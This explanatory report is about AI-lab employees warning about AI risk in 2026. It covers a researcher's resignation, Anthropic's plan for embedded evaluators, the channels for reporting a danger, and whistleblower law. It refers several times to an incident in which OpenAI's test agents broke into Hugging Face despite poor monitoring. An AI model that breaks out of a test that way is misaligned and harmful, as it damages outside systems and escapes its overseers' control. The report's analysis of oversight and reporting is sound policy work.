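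Their agreement matters because a single resignation is weak evidence. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and each has a one in a thousand chance each year of resigning with an alarming public statement even if the company's work is acceptably safe. At least one would then do so in about 95% of years. This is the unilateralist's curse again, applied to warnings instead of actions. Agreement from a senior colleague who works on the problem every day and stays at the company is harder to dismiss. However, many people join Anthropic because they already fear AI, so their opinions are not independent.

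Other people suspected a publicity campaign. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a warning that a product may become superhuman also advertises it. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the idea that the resignation was part of an "orchestrated campaign" but considers it irrelevant to whether the danger is real. The investor Jason Calacanis asked whether Anthropic wanted regulation that would suit it or whether its staff could see something others could not.

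Coxon's finances count against the suspicion in his case. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but he criticised it at least as harshly as he did Anthropic.

### What was already under way

Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the essay's three steps. AI companies would give independent evaluators permanent access, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards that limit the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

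It is tempting to credit Coxon with this, but much of it was already in motion.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 29 July | Sam Altman says he has discussed the "need" to slow AI |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces that it has paused some of its training |
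| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay, and Altman promises to match Anthropic's first step |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |

"Pacing the Frontier" was a short statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later more than 1,290 (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the statement by the next day, according to thezvi (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

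Amodei had publicly supported the idea of pacing AI six weeks before Coxon resigned. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that Amodei's essay doesn't mention Coxon. Amodei gave two reasons for his greater urgency, both of which predate the resignation: the speed at which AI was now helping to build better AI, and the recent incidents, above all the attack on Hugging Face.

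The offer of permanent access was newer, but Coxon hadn't asked for it in his posts. The review by METR and Redwood in August is a more obvious model for it, and Amodei named METR as an example of the kind of evaluator he had in mind. Four days would also be a short time to design such an arrangement, though a chief executive can announce a plan before anyone has worked out the details. Coxon may have affected when the essay came out and how many people read it, but it seems unlikely that he changed Amodei's mind.

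Altman made his promise in direct response to Amodei. Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*, a copy of a *Guardian* article, quotes Altman as calling independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea". Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. If Coxon hastened the essay, he also hastened Altman's promise and perhaps the weaker version in the White House accord, but probably by no more than days or weeks.

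Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would have desks, passes and company computers, and could speak directly to employees. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports, but not findings because they were unfavourable. Infobae objects that Anthropic had promised only to let others watch, and that any real slowdown would depend on competitors and governments. That is a fair description of the commitment. Amodei's defence is that a company that slows down alone gives its lead to less careful rivals.

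In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

The call for a slowdown may also have increased Chinese suspicion. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei wants to keep American controls on chip exports, so Chinese officials have some reason to see his appeal for cooperation as part of the competition with China.

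### What each way of speaking reveals

| Way of speaking | What others can check | Likely cost to the speaker | What rivals can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Executives can check everything, outsiders nothing | Managers may ignore or sideline her | Nothing |
| Confidential report to a regulator | The regulator can seek records, if the law allows it | Retaliation if the company identifies her | Little, unless the report gets out |
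| Leaked document | Readers can check what it records | Dismissal, a lawsuit or prosecution | Anything in it, possibly a method |
| Public judgement | Colleagues can agree or object, but the public can check little | Her job, unvested equity and perhaps her career | Usually only a rough idea of capabilities |

Executives are the best-informed audience for a warning, but they may also have a release date to meet. An internal report is useful even if they ignore it, because it creates a dated record. The two OpenAI employees could later show what they had said before the break-in, so nobody could dismiss their warnings as hindsight.

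A regulator can ask for evidence the employee doesn't have, and it isn't bound by the company's deadline. In the OpenAI case, it could have asked what the company was monitoring and who reviewed the results. But a regulator needs the power to act before the test ends and staff who understand the answers, and a confidential report can easily go unread for months.

Leaked documents differ most in what they reveal. The OpenAI contracts of 2024 exposed an employment practice and contained no technical information that a competitor could use. A document that shows a model is dangerous by describing how its developers trained it could do more harm than the original danger. The emails the *Times* saw were more like the contracts, because they concerned a management decision.

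Coxon's judgement was easy to endorse or dispute but hard to verify. His posts gave competitors very little. He said that capabilities were still improving quickly, which might encourage a rival, but OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying the same in public for months. He reached an enormous audience but had no specific complaint that anyone could investigate, whereas the two OpenAI employees had one but reached only executives who wanted the test to continue.

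Embedded evaluators could combine some advantages of these routes. They can check a claim against internal records, judge which details are sensitive and publish the rest. But employees have to believe that talking to them is safe, and OpenAI's firing of its main contact with METR will have made that harder to believe.

### When worried employees leave

Someone who resigns can speak more freely, but she stops seeing what the company does, and the company loses a person who might have noticed the next problem. In a hypothetical example, five cautious people see the results of a test, and each independently has a 20% chance of spotting a flaw and reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 67%. If one of them leaves and nobody similar replaces her, that falls to 59%, and if two leave it falls to 49%.

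The people who stay may also have less influence. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies in which management breaks up a team whose members have spoken out, then announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility.

How much is lost when an employee leaves depends on the work that person did. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure took little away from Anthropic's safety work and may have slowed the company's research very slightly. Hubinger's departure would probably do much more harm, because it would leave a gap in safety work, which both of them consider inadequate. He has told the public that there is no plan while continuing to look for one, which is possible only where an employer tolerates such statements.

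Departures can also put pressure on a company through the job market. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. By this reasoning, an employee who moves to a more careful competitor may do more good than one who leaves the industry.

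But Amodei concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices. thezvi believes that even the best practices are inadequate, which would make this a poor exchange. A skilled researcher who joins the more careful company also speeds up its work.

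### Covert interference by an employee

If one of the two OpenAI employees had responded to the executives' answer by secretly damaging the test, the break-in might not have happened that month. But OpenAI would have repaired the damage and tried again with the same monitoring, and nobody outside the company would have learned that the monitoring was poor. The break-in did at least lead to outside reviews and new controls.

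The saboteur would also have had to rely entirely on her own judgement, because nobody could have corrected a plan she kept secret. If she had sent a warning instead, an executive could have pointed out a safeguard she didn't know about, or a regulator could have asked a second expert. The sabotage would probably have been a crime, since laws against computer misuse can apply to employees who deliberately damage their employer's systems. Even if she had escaped detection, she could hardly have become a public witness afterwards, because any serious investigation of the test might have led to her.

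If the company did find out, it would probably take colleagues with similar fears off sensitive work, where they are most useful. Coxon's colleagues could support him publicly because agreeing with him did not make them suspects.

Companies and legislators already worry about insiders. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven, and prosecutors have not suggested that he wanted to slow AI. Two weeks earlier, two senators had introduced a bill on insider threats at the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), suppliers would have to report any known or suspected sabotage, as well as how they vet staff, control access and prevent tampering with models.

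Some restrictions on access are surely necessary, because foreign governments do try to steal AI technology. But tighter restrictions mean that fewer employees see enough of a project to recognise a danger outside their own work. OpenAI has already restricted access to some sensitive research. A confirmed case of sabotage motivated by fear of AI would strengthen the argument for restricting access further, and future whistleblowers would have less to report.

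### What the law protects in December 2026

| Law or proposal | Who can use it | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the act | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Serious dangers, security weaknesses and violations of federal AI law | Not passed |
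| New York's reporting portal | Workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct | Confidential complaints to the attorney general | Open |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and former staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | In force |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to learn what AI companies are doing. California then included it in SB 53, which protects certain employees from retaliation if they report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to tell employees who use it what the company is doing about their reports.

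Critics think the protection is too narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened the safeguards. As a pretraining researcher, Coxon would probably not have qualified, and a post on X is not a report to an authority. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Someone who had predicted the Hugging Face break-in exactly would have had trouble meeting that standard, because the break-in killed nobody and did little economic damage.

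Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. They give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the break-in and told the government. It is unclear whether current federal law would protect her, but the bill would probably give her some protection.

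Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November, and there was no sign by early December that Congress had passed it. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed adding almost the same protections to the annual defence bill. If neither version passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised many investigations of AI companies. The bill has had bipartisan support, so it may well return.

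New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited people who work at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. A legal briefing on Mondaq lists the powers she could use, including existing laws on data security and computer misuse, and the RAISE Act from January 2027. New York is also unusual in protecting private-sector employees who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken.

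The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office accepts reports confidentially. The directive can protect a person who goes public, for example if authorities have failed to act on her report or she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent danger. This makes it closer to the fourth commitment in "A Right to Warn" than the American laws are. But it protects reports of lawbreaking, so it may not protect an employee who warns that a lawful project could end in disaster.

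### The choice facing one employee

An engineer who thinks her team's model is dangerous should usually begin by asking colleagues what they have seen, because her fear may rest on an error they can correct. If they can't, she can send a written report to someone with the authority to stop the work. The report is more useful if it names the test that worried her and says what result would change her mind. "The agents contacted systems outside the test, and nobody reviewed the logs" is much easier to investigate than "we are moving too fast".

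If the managers do nothing, the employee's best next choice is probably an embedded evaluator, if there is one, and then a regulator. She should see a lawyer before she sends anything outside the company, since her protection may depend on her job title and the state she works in. The choice also depends on urgency, because a regulator that needs three months can't prevent an accident next week, though it may prevent a similar one next year.

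Going public makes more sense for an employee if the authorities have failed to act, or if she objects to the AI race itself, which no regulator currently has the power to stop. She can say what she believes and why without describing the model's design. If she needs a document to support her, her managers' reply to her warning is usually safer to release than a technical report.

An employee doesn't necessarily have to resign to speak out, as Hubinger's case shows. If she is the only person on her team who would refuse to approve a dangerous release, she may do more good by staying, at least until the company stops asking for her approval.
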